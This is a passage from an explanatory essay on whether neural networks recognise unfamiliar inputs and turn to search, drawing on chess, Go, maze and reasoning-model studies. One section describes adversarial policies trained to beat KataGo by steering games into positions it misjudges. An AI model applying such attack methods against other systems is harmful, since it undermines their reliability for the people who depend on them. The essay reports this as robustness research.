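All 201 of those answers began with written reasoning, although the instructions allowed only the move and a short explanation in a fixed format. Without being told to, Claude switched to a slower method on many random boards and hardly ever on the others. This resembles the fourth and fifth steps of the table-lookup argument, in which a system finds no matching entry and starts to search. But Claude may have been responding to difficulty, such as a check, rather than unfamiliarity.

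### Why the three studies seem to disagree

The studies tested different networks on different kinds of new position, and gave them different amounts of help.

| | Ruoss and colleagues | Mészáros and colleagues | Pleiss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Chess specialist | Chess specialist | General language models |
| Chess training | 15.3 billion engine scores | Engine's best move in 525 million positions | Unknown amount of chess text |
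| New positions | Human games and puzzles | Removed piece combinations, variants | Random moves, random placement |
| Who ensured legal moves | A separate program | Nobody | Nobody |

These differences explain much of the disagreement. A specialist network can play well on new positions from ordinary games but badly on a board with 15 knights. A language model that plays the main openings correctly can still fail on a random board, because few texts contain such boards and its training did not reward good moves on them. None of the studies tested a specialist network without search on the random boards from the third study, which would be the most direct comparison.

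The specialists' advantage probably comes from broad training on chess, not from size. Tang (2026) trained a 25-million-parameter network on about 13.3 million puzzle positions and the best move in each for *Generalization or Memorization?*. On checkmate puzzles whose positions it had not seen, the network found a correct move 82% of the time, compared with 28% for ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter language model further trained on chess text and games.

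Tang also trained the same small network on 54,681 positions from games between versions of Stockfish. This copy found a correct move in 2% of the puzzle positions and a legal move in 28%, while the first copy found a legal move in 98.5%. Tang attributes the difference to the kind of positions in the training data, but the first copy also trained on over 200 times as many, so amount and variety may both matter. Either way, a network can fail to learn the rules if its examples are too few or too similar, even if every example obeys them.

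Tang concludes that high puzzle scores reflect pattern matching, not a deeper understanding of chess. The small network shows that a system can solve puzzles without any other ability. But its patterns also applied to boards it had never seen, so they were not a table of stored positions.

Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes Queen, a 4-billion-parameter model in which a network from Leela processes the board position and a language model writes out the move and the reasons for it. Queen is rated 2697. Without the Leela network, it lost all 32 of its games and is rated 514. The language model had learned to depend on the Leela network, so 514 is not a fair estimate of how well an ordinary language model can play, but most of Queen's chess skill evidently came from the Leela network.

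Specialist chess networks have also continued to improve. *Chessformer* (Monroe et al., 2026) added over 100 Elo points to Leela with a network that represents each square as a separate token.

### The same position in a new form

Other researchers change how a position looks without changing its value, so that they don't have to compare easy boards with hard ones. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, rotated boards without pawns by half a turn. Only pawns have a fixed direction of movement, so the rotated position should be worth the same. A system that turned every board to a standard orientation, like the tic-tac-toe program in the first section, would give both versions the same score.

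Six general models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 500 such pairs. Even the most consistent model scored the two versions within 300 centipawns of each other, a large margin, in only 10.6% of pairs. The models often declared the rotated boards illegal, perhaps because the pieces stood on the wrong side for their colour. In nearly half the pairs, the original allowed castling and the rotated board did not, but Hu and colleagues kept only pairs that Stockfish scored almost equally. The models' judgements therefore depended heavily on where pieces usually stand.

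Co and Konuganti, in *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, kept the same positions and changed a rule. In atomic chess, a capture also blows up the pieces around it. They gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 the new rule and chose positions where a move that looks good in standard chess is bad in atomic chess. The models' moves reduced their chance of winning by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under atomic rules as under standard rules on the same boards. More reasoning made the reduction smaller but did not close the gap between the two sets of rules.

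Unlike the tic-tac-toe table, these models took the rule change into account in their reasoning. But they sometimes chose a move as if the old rule still applied, after working out in writing that the move was bad under the new one.

*Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, a companion paper, reports that performance collapsed when the prompt omitted the rule, so the models made some use of it. It also reports that the gap between the two sets of rules was hidden in positions not selected to conflict with standard habits. A test on ordinary atomic positions could therefore have missed the problem, because those habits often still lead to good moves.

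## Whether a network can tell that an input is unfamiliar

A system that searches only when its fast response is inadequate needs a signal to start the search. In the table-lookup argument, that signal is a failed lookup. When a key is missing from a program's hash map, the input is new, the table has no right answer for it, and getting one takes more computation. In a neural network, each of these three things can be true without the others.

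| Case | Is the input new? | Is the fast response probably wrong? | Would more thinking help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sum that the modular addition network never saw | Yes | No | No |
| Guessing the next roll of a die | No | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 choosing a move in a common chess position | No | No | Yes |

Knowing that an input is unfamiliar isn't enough to tell whether more computation would help. After grokking, the modular addition network got nearly all the unseen sums right, so searching for the answers would have helped little. Every language model is familiar with dice, but any guess at the roll of a fair die is wrong five times in six on average, however long the model thinks. In common chess positions, GPT-5 already chose good legal moves with minimal reasoning, and chose better ones with moderate reasoning.

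The decision to search should depend on whether search will help. Newness and likely error are only clues to that.

### How often a table would miss

A log of past states is enough to estimate how often a table would miss. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method during the Second World War, while working on German ciphers. If N is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of states that occur exactly once among them, then

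probability that the next state is new ≈ N₁ / N

If a program has logged 10,000 states and 1,470 of them occur only once, the estimated chance that the next state is new is 1,470 / 10,000, or 14.7%. This is because, if the log is shuffled at random, the chance that the last entry matches none of the other 9,999 is exactly 14.7%. The next state is in almost the same position, except that the program compares it with 10,000 entries instead of 9,999.

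For a log of this size, the true rate is within about 5 percentage points of the estimate with 95% confidence, according to a guarantee in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of states, and the error is usually much smaller.

The estimate assumes that the states are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Successive positions from one chess game are not independent, so a chess log should include only one position per game. If the distribution shifts, the old log no longer represents the states the network receives.

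The result also depends on the lookup key. If the program rotates each board to a standard orientation, some states that seemed unique will match others. If 600 of the 1,470 do, 870 singletons remain, and the estimated miss rate falls to 8.7%. Both estimates measure only how often a state will be new. A network that has learned a general rule may still respond correctly to all of the new states.

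### Facts that appear once

New questions about facts that follow no rule do lead to errors, and Kalai and colleagues use the Good–Turing estimate to calculate how many. Their result concerns base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet trained further to be assistants.

They assume that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. Birthdays are a good example, because knowing Einstein's is no help with anyone else's. Let sr be the number of questions that training answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N. Let E be the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. With a probability of at least 99%,

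error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The share of facts that appear only once in the training data is an estimate of how often real text states a fact missing from that data. A base model imitates real text, so it states facts of this kind about as often, but it has to guess them.

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all answers it rates above 1/E each and how often those answers occur in real text. Ordinary training tends to keep δ small, because when δ is large, simply scaling those probabilities up or down could reduce the loss.

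If sr is 14.7% and δ is zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 13.6% with a billion training examples. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get close to this limit, with an error rate of about 14.7%. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone subtracts 90 percentage points, so the formula gives no useful lower bound.

The theorem also assumes that the training data contains no mistakes, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that questions in use resemble those in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. A model can avoid errors, however, by giving up calibration. They give the example of a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". The database part is a hash map that reports when a key is missing. The system makes no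 errors, but it is badly calibrated because it outputs "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in real text.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala linked calibration to invented statements. Das and Srivastava use the same framework in *Innovation* (2026) but look at a simpler quantity, the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. They show that if this probability is above zero, the model will almost certainly produce some false statements, whether or not it is calibrated.

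The proof assumes that true statements are rare and that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. The second assumption rules out learning a general rule, so the result applies to birthdays but not to sums. A network that can add will rate "4,357 + 8,936 = 13,293" above "4,357 + 8,936 = 13,294", even if neither was in its training data.

### Errors that thinking can fix

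Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. When they asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts.

The fast response was wrong in both cases, but reasoning helps only with counting the letters. A model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes the letters hard to count directly. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and found one D. Reasoning cannot supply a birthday that was never in the training data. A model that detects that the date is missing should look it up or decline to answer.

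Developers can train a model to decline to answer, but common tests discourage it. If a right answer scores 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, guessing never scores lower than declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in a test's instructions, giving 1 point for a correct answer and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average by answering, and 0 by declining. This scoring rewards a model for estimating how likely it is to be wrong, but not for detecting that a question is new.

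### Declining by default

At least one language model has an internal mechanism that works somewhat like a miss signal. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers questions about which sport a person plays. In a conversation with a user, features that represent being unable to answer are active by default. Other features suppress them when the person's name is familiar to the model.

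The suppression works for the basketball player Michael Jordan, and the model answers "Basketball". Nothing suppresses the default for Michael Batkin, an invented name, so the model replies that it can't find a record of such a person. Without the conversation format, the same model completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The researchers attribute the difference to the training that turned the base model into an assistant.

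The researchers tested the mechanism by changing the features directly. When they activated the known-answer features, the model said that Batkin played chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, the model sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the unknown-name features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and the other changes had to be large to have much effect. The researchers think they found only part of the mechanism.

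A hash map lookup also reports "not found" unless it finds a match. But Claude's match seems to depend mainly on the name in the question, even though the right answer depends on the whole question. Asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. His name had weakly activated the features for a known answer, and these partly suppressed the model's default of declining to answer. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked about a less famous researcher.

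The tic-tac-toe table had a similar fault, because its key included the board but not the rules. Both systems matched part of the situation and gave an answer that did not fit the whole.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found related features in Google's small Gemma 2 models. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. To find features that told the two groups apart, they scored each one by

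(share of unknown names that activate it) − (share of known names that activate it)

A feature that was active for 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.7. The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of name. One of them responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", so a small change was enough to make a famous name count as unknown.

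These features affected the answers. Strengthening the feature for unknown names made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and removing it from the model's weights made the model decline far less often. The feature also weakened a later step, in which parts of the model called attention heads collect facts about the name.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, and they had the same effect in the version trained for conversation. That training apparently connected an existing signal to a new response. The connection was incomplete, because the model still leaned towards "yes" when the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name.

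Their definition of "unknown" depends on the model's wrong answers, which makes it hard to separate newness from error. A name that appeared often in training could count as unknown if the model had failed to learn the facts. As a check, the researchers tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The features for unknown names were more active on these titles, which suggests that they respond to newness to some extent.

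A different feature, in an earlier Gemma model, predicted wrong answers among the questions the model attempted. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the feature was more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. In ordinary text, it responded to statements that something was undisclosed or still under investigation. These models therefore carry some information about likely errors as well as unknown names, but neither feature indicates whether more thinking would help.

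### Disagreement between networks

A developer can also look for unfamiliar inputs by training several networks and comparing their answers. The networks should agree where the training data determines what to do. Elsewhere, they may disagree because of chance differences in training. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to video games with a method called ExpGen.

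ExpGen trains ten networks to earn reward and one more to visit as many different states as possible. In a new level, it works as follows:

1. Each of the ten networks proposes an action.
2. If enough of them agree, the program takes that action.
3. If not, the exploring network takes over for a random number of steps.
4. The program then consults the ten networks again.

Suppose at least eight of the ten networks must agree. If nine choose "up", the program moves up. If five choose "up", three "left" and two "right", it explores for a random number of steps. Otherwise it might get stuck in a loop where the exploring network moves it to a new square and the ten networks move it straight back.

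Zisselman and colleagues trained on 200 levels of each game and tested on new ones. ExpGen solved 83% of new levels in Maze and 74% in Heist, where the player has to collect keys to reach a gem. A standard single network solved 56% and 24%. Ghosh and colleagues' combined policy, which plays more randomly when its four networks disagree, solved 66% and 45%. ExpGen did better than both, so it helps to have a network that has learned how to explore.

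Exploration carried over to new levels much better than reward-seeking did. In Maze, the exploring network scored only 1.7% lower on new levels than on training levels, while a reward-seeking network scored 38.8% lower. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that a network can easily memorise the route to a reward, whereas exploring requires more varied behaviour.

With the method, the average score fell from 4.9 to 4.0 in Leaper and from 7.8 to 5.5 in Plunder. In Dodgeball it rose only from 2.2 to 2.9. Exploring a maze does little harm beyond taking time, but exploring may be more harmful in games where a wrong move can end the attempt. Zisselman and colleagues warn that it could also lead to disaster in some real tasks.

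ExpGen has a clear signal and a fallback, as the fourth and fifth steps of the table-lookup argument require. Its fallback is the exploring network, which moves the program to a different state, where the other networks may agree. The exploring network also responds fast, without comparing possible plans, so it doesn't search deliberately.

Disagreement among networks also does not directly measure whether an input is new. Ten networks that had each learned modular addition would agree on sums that none of them had seen. Networks can also agree on a mistake. If ten networks were trained on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, they would probably all steer the agent past a coin placed elsewhere, and there would be no disagreement to prompt the program to explore.

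### What starts the search

A system also needs a way to turn a signal into a decision to search. One option is a separate supervisor, such as System 0, which assesses the situation before each move in a modified version of Pac-Man and chooses either a trained policy or a tree search. Arbitrary switching between the two did not work, but some switching rules did better than either method alone. The designers supplied these rules, so the policy did not have to learn when to hand over to the search.

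*Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues, 2025) describes SOFAI, a system whose supervisor waits for a fast answer before deciding whether to use a slower method. The supervisor first checks the answer and the fast method's reported confidence and past results. If the answer seems good enough, or there is no time for anything else, the supervisor accepts it. Otherwise it may start the slow method at once, or first compare the expected improvement with the extra time it would take. Daw and colleagues' rule for rats, by contrast, compared only the uncertainty of the two estimates.

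In one test, SOFAI moved through grids with hidden penalties. The fast method chose whichever move had worked best from that square before, and the slow method weighed each move's progress and safety. The average penalty per route was 622 for the fast method alone, 208 for the slow method alone, and 156 for SOFAI. SOFAI took 42% as long as the slow method. It relied on the slow method at first and used the fast one more as its record of past moves grew.

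After every 25 routes, the supervisor also replayed some recent ones, using only the slow method from the first point where it had relied on the fast one. If the replays went better, it became more likely to use the slow method. The replays give direct evidence of whether more thinking would have helped, which newness and low confidence do not.

SOFAI also solved planning problems, such as stacking blocks in a given order. The supervisor estimated each problem's difficulty from features such as the number of possible actions and goals. It used the slow planner's record on similar problems to judge whether that planner could finish within the time limit. The decision to use the slow planner depended on the quality of the fast plan, the difficulty of the problem and the time available, so a problem that was new but easy would not need the slow planner.

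### Models that choose how long to reason

A language model can also learn to make this decision itself. In the usual method, reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct final answers and sometimes deducts a little for length. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and each 1,000 tokens deducts 0.1. If 3,000 tokens of reasoning raise the chance of a right answer from 20% to 80%, they add 0.6 points on average and lose 0.3, so training reinforces the reasoning. If they raise the chance only from 90% to 95%, the gain of 0.05 is smaller than the deduction, so training reinforces a short answer.

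This reward doesn't depend on whether a problem is new. The model learns to reason at length on the kinds of problem where doing so increased its reward in training. For a new kind of problem, the choice to start reasoning is a fast response, and it can be wrong for the same reasons as any other. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) makes a related criticism of methods that shorten reasoning, arguing that they mostly over-train a model on one distribution of problems.

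*Thinker* (Chung, Du and Fu, 2025) trains the judgement more directly. The model answers within a strict token limit, evaluates that answer, refines it with more thought, and summarises the result. This trains it to respond to the quality of its first attempt. Average accuracy rose from 25.6% to 27.3% for one small model and from 45.9% to 51.0% for another. The first model's quick answers reached 25.2% with fewer than 1,000 tokens, so the slower stages added only about two points.

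Some models released in 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, can decide whether to reason before they answer and for how long. Their developers call this adaptive thinking. Anthropic says its model decides based on the complexity of the request, which is closer to judging whether thinking would help than whether the input is new. But this describes what the model should do and doesn't establish which cues it learned to use.

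GPT-5 reasoned for roughly five times as long on random chess positions as on familiar ones. This is some evidence that it can tell when a position is unfamiliar, but the random positions were also harder in some ways, which may explain some of the extra reasoning.

### Whether newness lengthens reasoning

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tried to separate newness from difficulty. They trained a transformer from scratch to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that tries promising squares first, and then give a route through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. They used the number of steps A* needs as an exact measure of a maze's difficulty.

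One method generated all 500,000 training mazes. On new mazes made the same way, the model found a valid route 80% of the time, and it generally wrote more for mazes that were harder for A*. For mazes made by a different method, *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.02 between the length of the model's working and the difficulty of the maze, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

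The researchers then removed all the walls, which should have made the task trivial. The model found a valid route in only 5 of 100 empty grids. On some of the easiest grids, it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of the working reflects how far a problem is from the training data, not how hard it is. The empty grids support this, because they were easy but unfamiliar, and some produced very long working. The finding that length did not correlate with difficulty on the unfamiliar mazes is weaker evidence, because it does not show that length grew with unfamiliarity.

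The extra length also did little good, because in most of the empty grids the search steps the model wrote did not lead to a route. The student model that learned to colour graphs also kept writing up to its token limit when given mathematics problems. Both models produced long output on unfamiliar inputs, but neither showed any sign of having recognised the input as unfamiliar and chosen a better method.

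The maze model learned by imitating worked examples and was not rewarded for reasoning for a useful length, so the result may not apply to models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. A better test for those models would keep the difficulty fixed and change only the familiarity, for example by using Hu and colleagues' pairs of original and rotated chess boards. If a model consistently reasoned longer about the rotated boards, the unfamiliar arrangement would probably be the cause.

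## What deliberate search adds on unfamiliar problems

Suppose a system does switch to search on an unfamiliar problem. According to the fifth step of the table-lookup argument, the search then finds an answer without being limited by what the system has stored. This is true of minimax in tic-tac-toe, which needs only the rules and enough time. Go and mathematics have far too many possibilities to try them all, so modern systems use a trained network to choose which ones to examine and to judge the results. Such a search could fail on the same problems as the network that guides it.

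### Strength with and without search

On ordinary problems, search can make a network far stronger. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned through expert iteration. The trained network could play alone, by choosing the move it rated most probable, or guide a tree search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared the two in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, while the program with five seconds of search per move reached 5,185.

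Under the Elo formula, the weaker player should win this share of games:

1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

With a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000. It was still a strong player. An earlier DeepMind program that used search to beat the European champion in 2015 was rated 3,144, only 89 points higher.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far search and training can replace each other. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex by a method much like AlphaGo Zero's and saved copies at many stages of training. On a 9 × 9 board, these copies played with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. A network with ten times as much training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search.

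Whether more training or more search takes less total computation depends on how many moves the system will play. Suppose training takes 10¹⁶ operations and the search for each move takes 10¹². Ten times as much training adds 9 × 10¹⁶ operations and saves about 9.3 × 10¹¹ per move, so it reduces the total after about 96,000 moves.

Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones explains that a search has to improve the answer in only one position, while training has to improve the answers in every position the network might meet. This is also a reason to expect search to help with unfamiliar problems, since all of its compute goes into the problem at hand. But the Hex networks played the game they had trained on, so the amount of search needed to replace a given amount of training may be quite different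 for a problem that training did not cover.

### How a network guides the search

AlphaGo Zero's search consists of many short simulations. In each one, the program works as follows:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows the most promising move, then the most promising reply, and so on until it reaches a position that is not yet in its tree.
2. The network evaluates this new position in one forward pass. It gives a probability for each move and a value for the position, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
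3. The program adds this value to the running average of every move that led there, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

After the last simulation, it favours the move it has tried most often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the rule that decides which move is most promising in step 1. The program picks the move a with the highest total of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

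Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gave it, N(s, a) is the number of times the program has tried it, N(s) is the total number of tries across all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus like the one in Anthony and colleagues' Hex program, except that it also grows with the total number of tries, so the program eventually tries moves it has neglected.

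Suppose that c is 1 and that the program has run 100 simulations with these results:

| Move | Network's probability | Times tried | Average value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 79 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.175 |
| B | 0.39 | 21 | 0.02 | 0.177 | 0.197 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The next simulation starts with B, because the search has examined it less than its probability warrants. If A keeps its average of 0.10 and receives most of the simulations, the search first tries move C after about 200 of them. If the network had given C a probability of 0.001, this would take about 11,000 simulations, and with 0.0001 it would take about a million. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training. So if the network gives the best move in an unfamiliar position a very low probability, the search may never examine it.

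Errors can also enter through the network's value estimates, which the search averages. Suppose the network misjudges each of 100 positions by 0.3, too high or too low at random. The errors largely cancel, and the average is typically off by only 0.03. But if all 100 positions share a feature that the network always overrates by 0.3, the average is also off by 0.3, and searching more positions with that feature doesn't reduce the error.

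### New mazes and new levels

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested how much this matters using MuZero, a DeepMind program that resembles AlphaGo Zero but does not start with the rules. It searches within a model it has learned, which predicts the results of its actions.

They first switched off different uses of search on eight tasks, including Go, Sokoban and several video games. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0 and the full program gets 100.

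| Where the program used deeper search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 47 |
| To choose moves during training | 67 |
| To compute what the network should learn | 69 |
| Both of these | 90 |
| Both of these, and at test time | 100 |

Most of the benefit came from search during training, and the network's fast responses already reflected that benefit before the test. Search at test time made a large difference only in Go and in a task of swinging a jointed pendulum upright.

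The program had trained on these tasks. To test it on new states, Hamrick and colleagues trained it on 5, 10 or 100 mazes from a simplified version of Pac-Man and then gave it mazes it had not seen. Searching with the learned model raised its scores very slightly when it ran up to about 125 simulations per move. With more simulations the scores fell sharply, because small errors in the model add up along a long imagined path.

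Hamrick and colleagues then let the program search with the game's own simulator, which makes no such errors. This helped more, especially when the program had trained on few mazes. But the gains levelled off far below the score of a program trained on the new kind of maze, and scores began to fall at 3,125 simulations. Since the simulator was accurate, they attribute this fall to errors in the learned policy and values.

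Another of their experiments shows how much the search depended on the policy to avoid states whose values the network estimated poorly. They replaced the guided search with breadth-first search, which examines every action at one depth before going deeper. Sokoban has five possible actions in each state, so five simulations are enough to try each once, and the program then takes the action with the highest value. It played far worse than the policy did without search, probably because the network had learned accurate values only for states it often visited.

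Suppose, for example, that one action is worth 0.5 and the other four are worth 0.3 each. The policy almost never takes those four, so the learned estimates of their values are poor. Each estimate is independently 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low, with equal probability. The probability that at least one of the four appears to be worth 0.6 is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or 94%, so a search that relies on these estimates will nearly always choose a worse action, while the policy alone would choose the best one.

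Hamrick and colleagues' conclusion weakens the case for using search as a fallback in new situations. Search that relies on the policy and values will do badly if they do not generalise, and if they do, it is unclear how much the system needs the search.

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, got a more favourable result with a version of the same program. They trained it on 500 levels of each of 16 video games and tested it on new levels, scoring each game from 0 to 1. MuZero averaged 0.50, while a program as similar as possible but with no model or planning averaged 0.36.

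However, Anand and colleagues count search during training as planning, so this difference does not measure what search adds when the program meets a new level. They also trained a third program that learned to predict the results of its actions but did not search, and it averaged 0.45 on the new levels. Learning to predict therefore accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.14 difference, more than the 0.05 or so left for search in training and play together. Further training in prediction raised MuZero's score to as much as 0.64.

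The gains were also smaller when the goal changed. Anand and colleagues trained MuZero on ten tasks with a simulated robot arm, and it succeeded 97.6% of the time. On new tasks with the same arm, it succeeded 26.5% of the time, compared with 6.8% for the program without planning. With 45 training tasks, the success rates on new tasks were 17.7% with planning and 10.8% without. They suggest that the model may represent mainly what mattered in the training tasks, and that the program still had to learn what the new task rewarded. The minimax player in tic-tac-toe likewise needed to be told the new rule.

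### Blind spots in Go programs

The programs in those experiments searched a few hundred positions, or a few thousand at most. Research on KataGo, an open-source Go program far stronger than any human player, suggests that even a much larger search would not overcome the network's errors. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat KataGo. These opponents play Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but they steer the game towards a kind of position that KataGo misjudges.

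Adversarial policies won more than 99% of games against KataGo when it did not search, and more than 97% when it searched enough to be superhuman. When it searched 10 million positions per move, they still won 72%. More search reduced the weakness but did not remove it, and required an enormous amount of computation.

KataGo's developers then added positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that a newly trained opponent could still win 56% of games against the May 2024 version running 65,536 simulations per move. Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence did not remove the weakness, and neither did using a different type of network. More search did make another weakness the researchers found much less of a problem, so search does correct some errors.

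Amateur Go players easily learn to recognise the feature that KataGo misses. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the network fails to represent this feature, even after training on many examples in which it decides the game. This fits the case above in which the averaged evaluations share an error. If the network misjudges nearly every position on the way to the loss, the search cannot detect the loss until it is close enough to reach it directly.

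### Written reasoning in unfamiliar tasks

A language model that reasons in writing depends on its network even more heavily, because the same network proposes each step, carries it out and judges whether it worked. Written reasoning can still help with unfamiliar states. GPT-5's losses on random chess boards fell by almost two thirds when it reasoned for longer, though in other experiments written reasoning has failed.

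In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on letter-string puzzles, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The puzzles used two operations. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each puzzle required two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the answer.

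The models solved every puzzle that used a combination from the training data. When the researchers tested a combination they had left out, the models solved 0.01% of the puzzles, although they had trained on both operations in the other combinations. Asked to rotate APPLE twice, for example, a model would correctly write NCCYR, but then follow the most similar combination from its training and shift the letters, giving CCYRN. The right answer is APPLE, because two rotations of 13 places bring every letter back to where it started.

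A model can also reach the right answer by the wrong route. Some models trained only on "rotate, then shift" and had to do "shift, then rotate". Their intermediate strings were always wrong and their answers always right. They seem to have used the familiar order, which gives the same result:

- rotate, then shift: APPLE → NCCYR → CCYRN
- shift, then rotate: APPLE → PPLEA → CCYRN

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Zhao and colleagues saw similar patterns in models of different sizes, including two existing language models that they trained further on the puzzles.

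They conclude that written reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem. If no single error can cost more than B, then with high probability

error in use ≤ error in training + 2B × Δ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows

where Δ measures the difference between the two distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap at all. The theorem sets an upper limit on the error and does not show that the error will be anywhere near it. If Δ is above one half, the limit is higher than B, the worst possible result, so it rules nothing out. The network that learned modular addition illustrates the gap. Its training sums and the remaining sums do not overlap at all, which makes Δ equal to 1, and it still got nearly all the remaining sums right.

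The experiment is also a limited test of deliberate search, because the models learned to write out one fixed route of two steps, with no practice in trying alternatives or checking a result. They quickly learned the new combination when it made up roughly 15 in every 100,000 examples in a further round of training.

In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, a model trained on ordinary text. That text is public, so they could count how often words and phrases occurred in it. They gave the model common tasks and rarer versions of them, such as arithmetic with longer numbers, decimals or binary digits. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

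| Task | Version | Immediate answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Common | 33.3 | 89.8 |
| Arithmetic | Rare | 11.3 | 39.3 |
| Counting items in a list | Common | 40.5 | 43.1 |
| Counting items in a list | Rare | 21.4 | 19.2 |
| Capitalising book titles | Common | 87.5 | 26.7 |
| Capitalising book titles | Rare | 47.8 | 53.1 |

Li and colleagues take this as evidence that written reasoning widens the gap between common and rare inputs. In arithmetic, it added 56 points on common problems and 28 on rare ones. As a ratio, though, the gain was larger on rare problems, where scores rose by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.7 on common ones. The chess results for GPT-5 can be read in the same two ways. Longer numbers and binary digits are not only rarer but also make a problem harder.

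The book-title results come closest to what the table-lookup argument predicts. With the usual capitalisation, the model could often recall a well-known title directly, and written reasoning only added chances to make mistakes. In the rare version, which asked for a capital at the start of the last word, recall was less useful and written reasoning did slightly better than answering directly.

Stored patterns can also cause errors during reasoning. Li and colleagues looked at the model's 20 most likely next tokens (words or symbols) at each point and checked whether it favored those that most often followed the preceding words in its training text. In one example, after listing the fruits it had been given, the model wrote that one was "appearing 5" times, a common phrase but the wrong number. Associations with the immediately preceding words were the main influence on up to 67% of the wrong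 tokens. A model that reasons at length therefore has many more chances to fall back on a stored pattern, and one such error can spoil every later step.

### Long puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, reports the best-known negative result. It compares reasoning models with similar models that do not reason at length, on puzzles of varying size. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero.

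One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and thirteen take 8,191.

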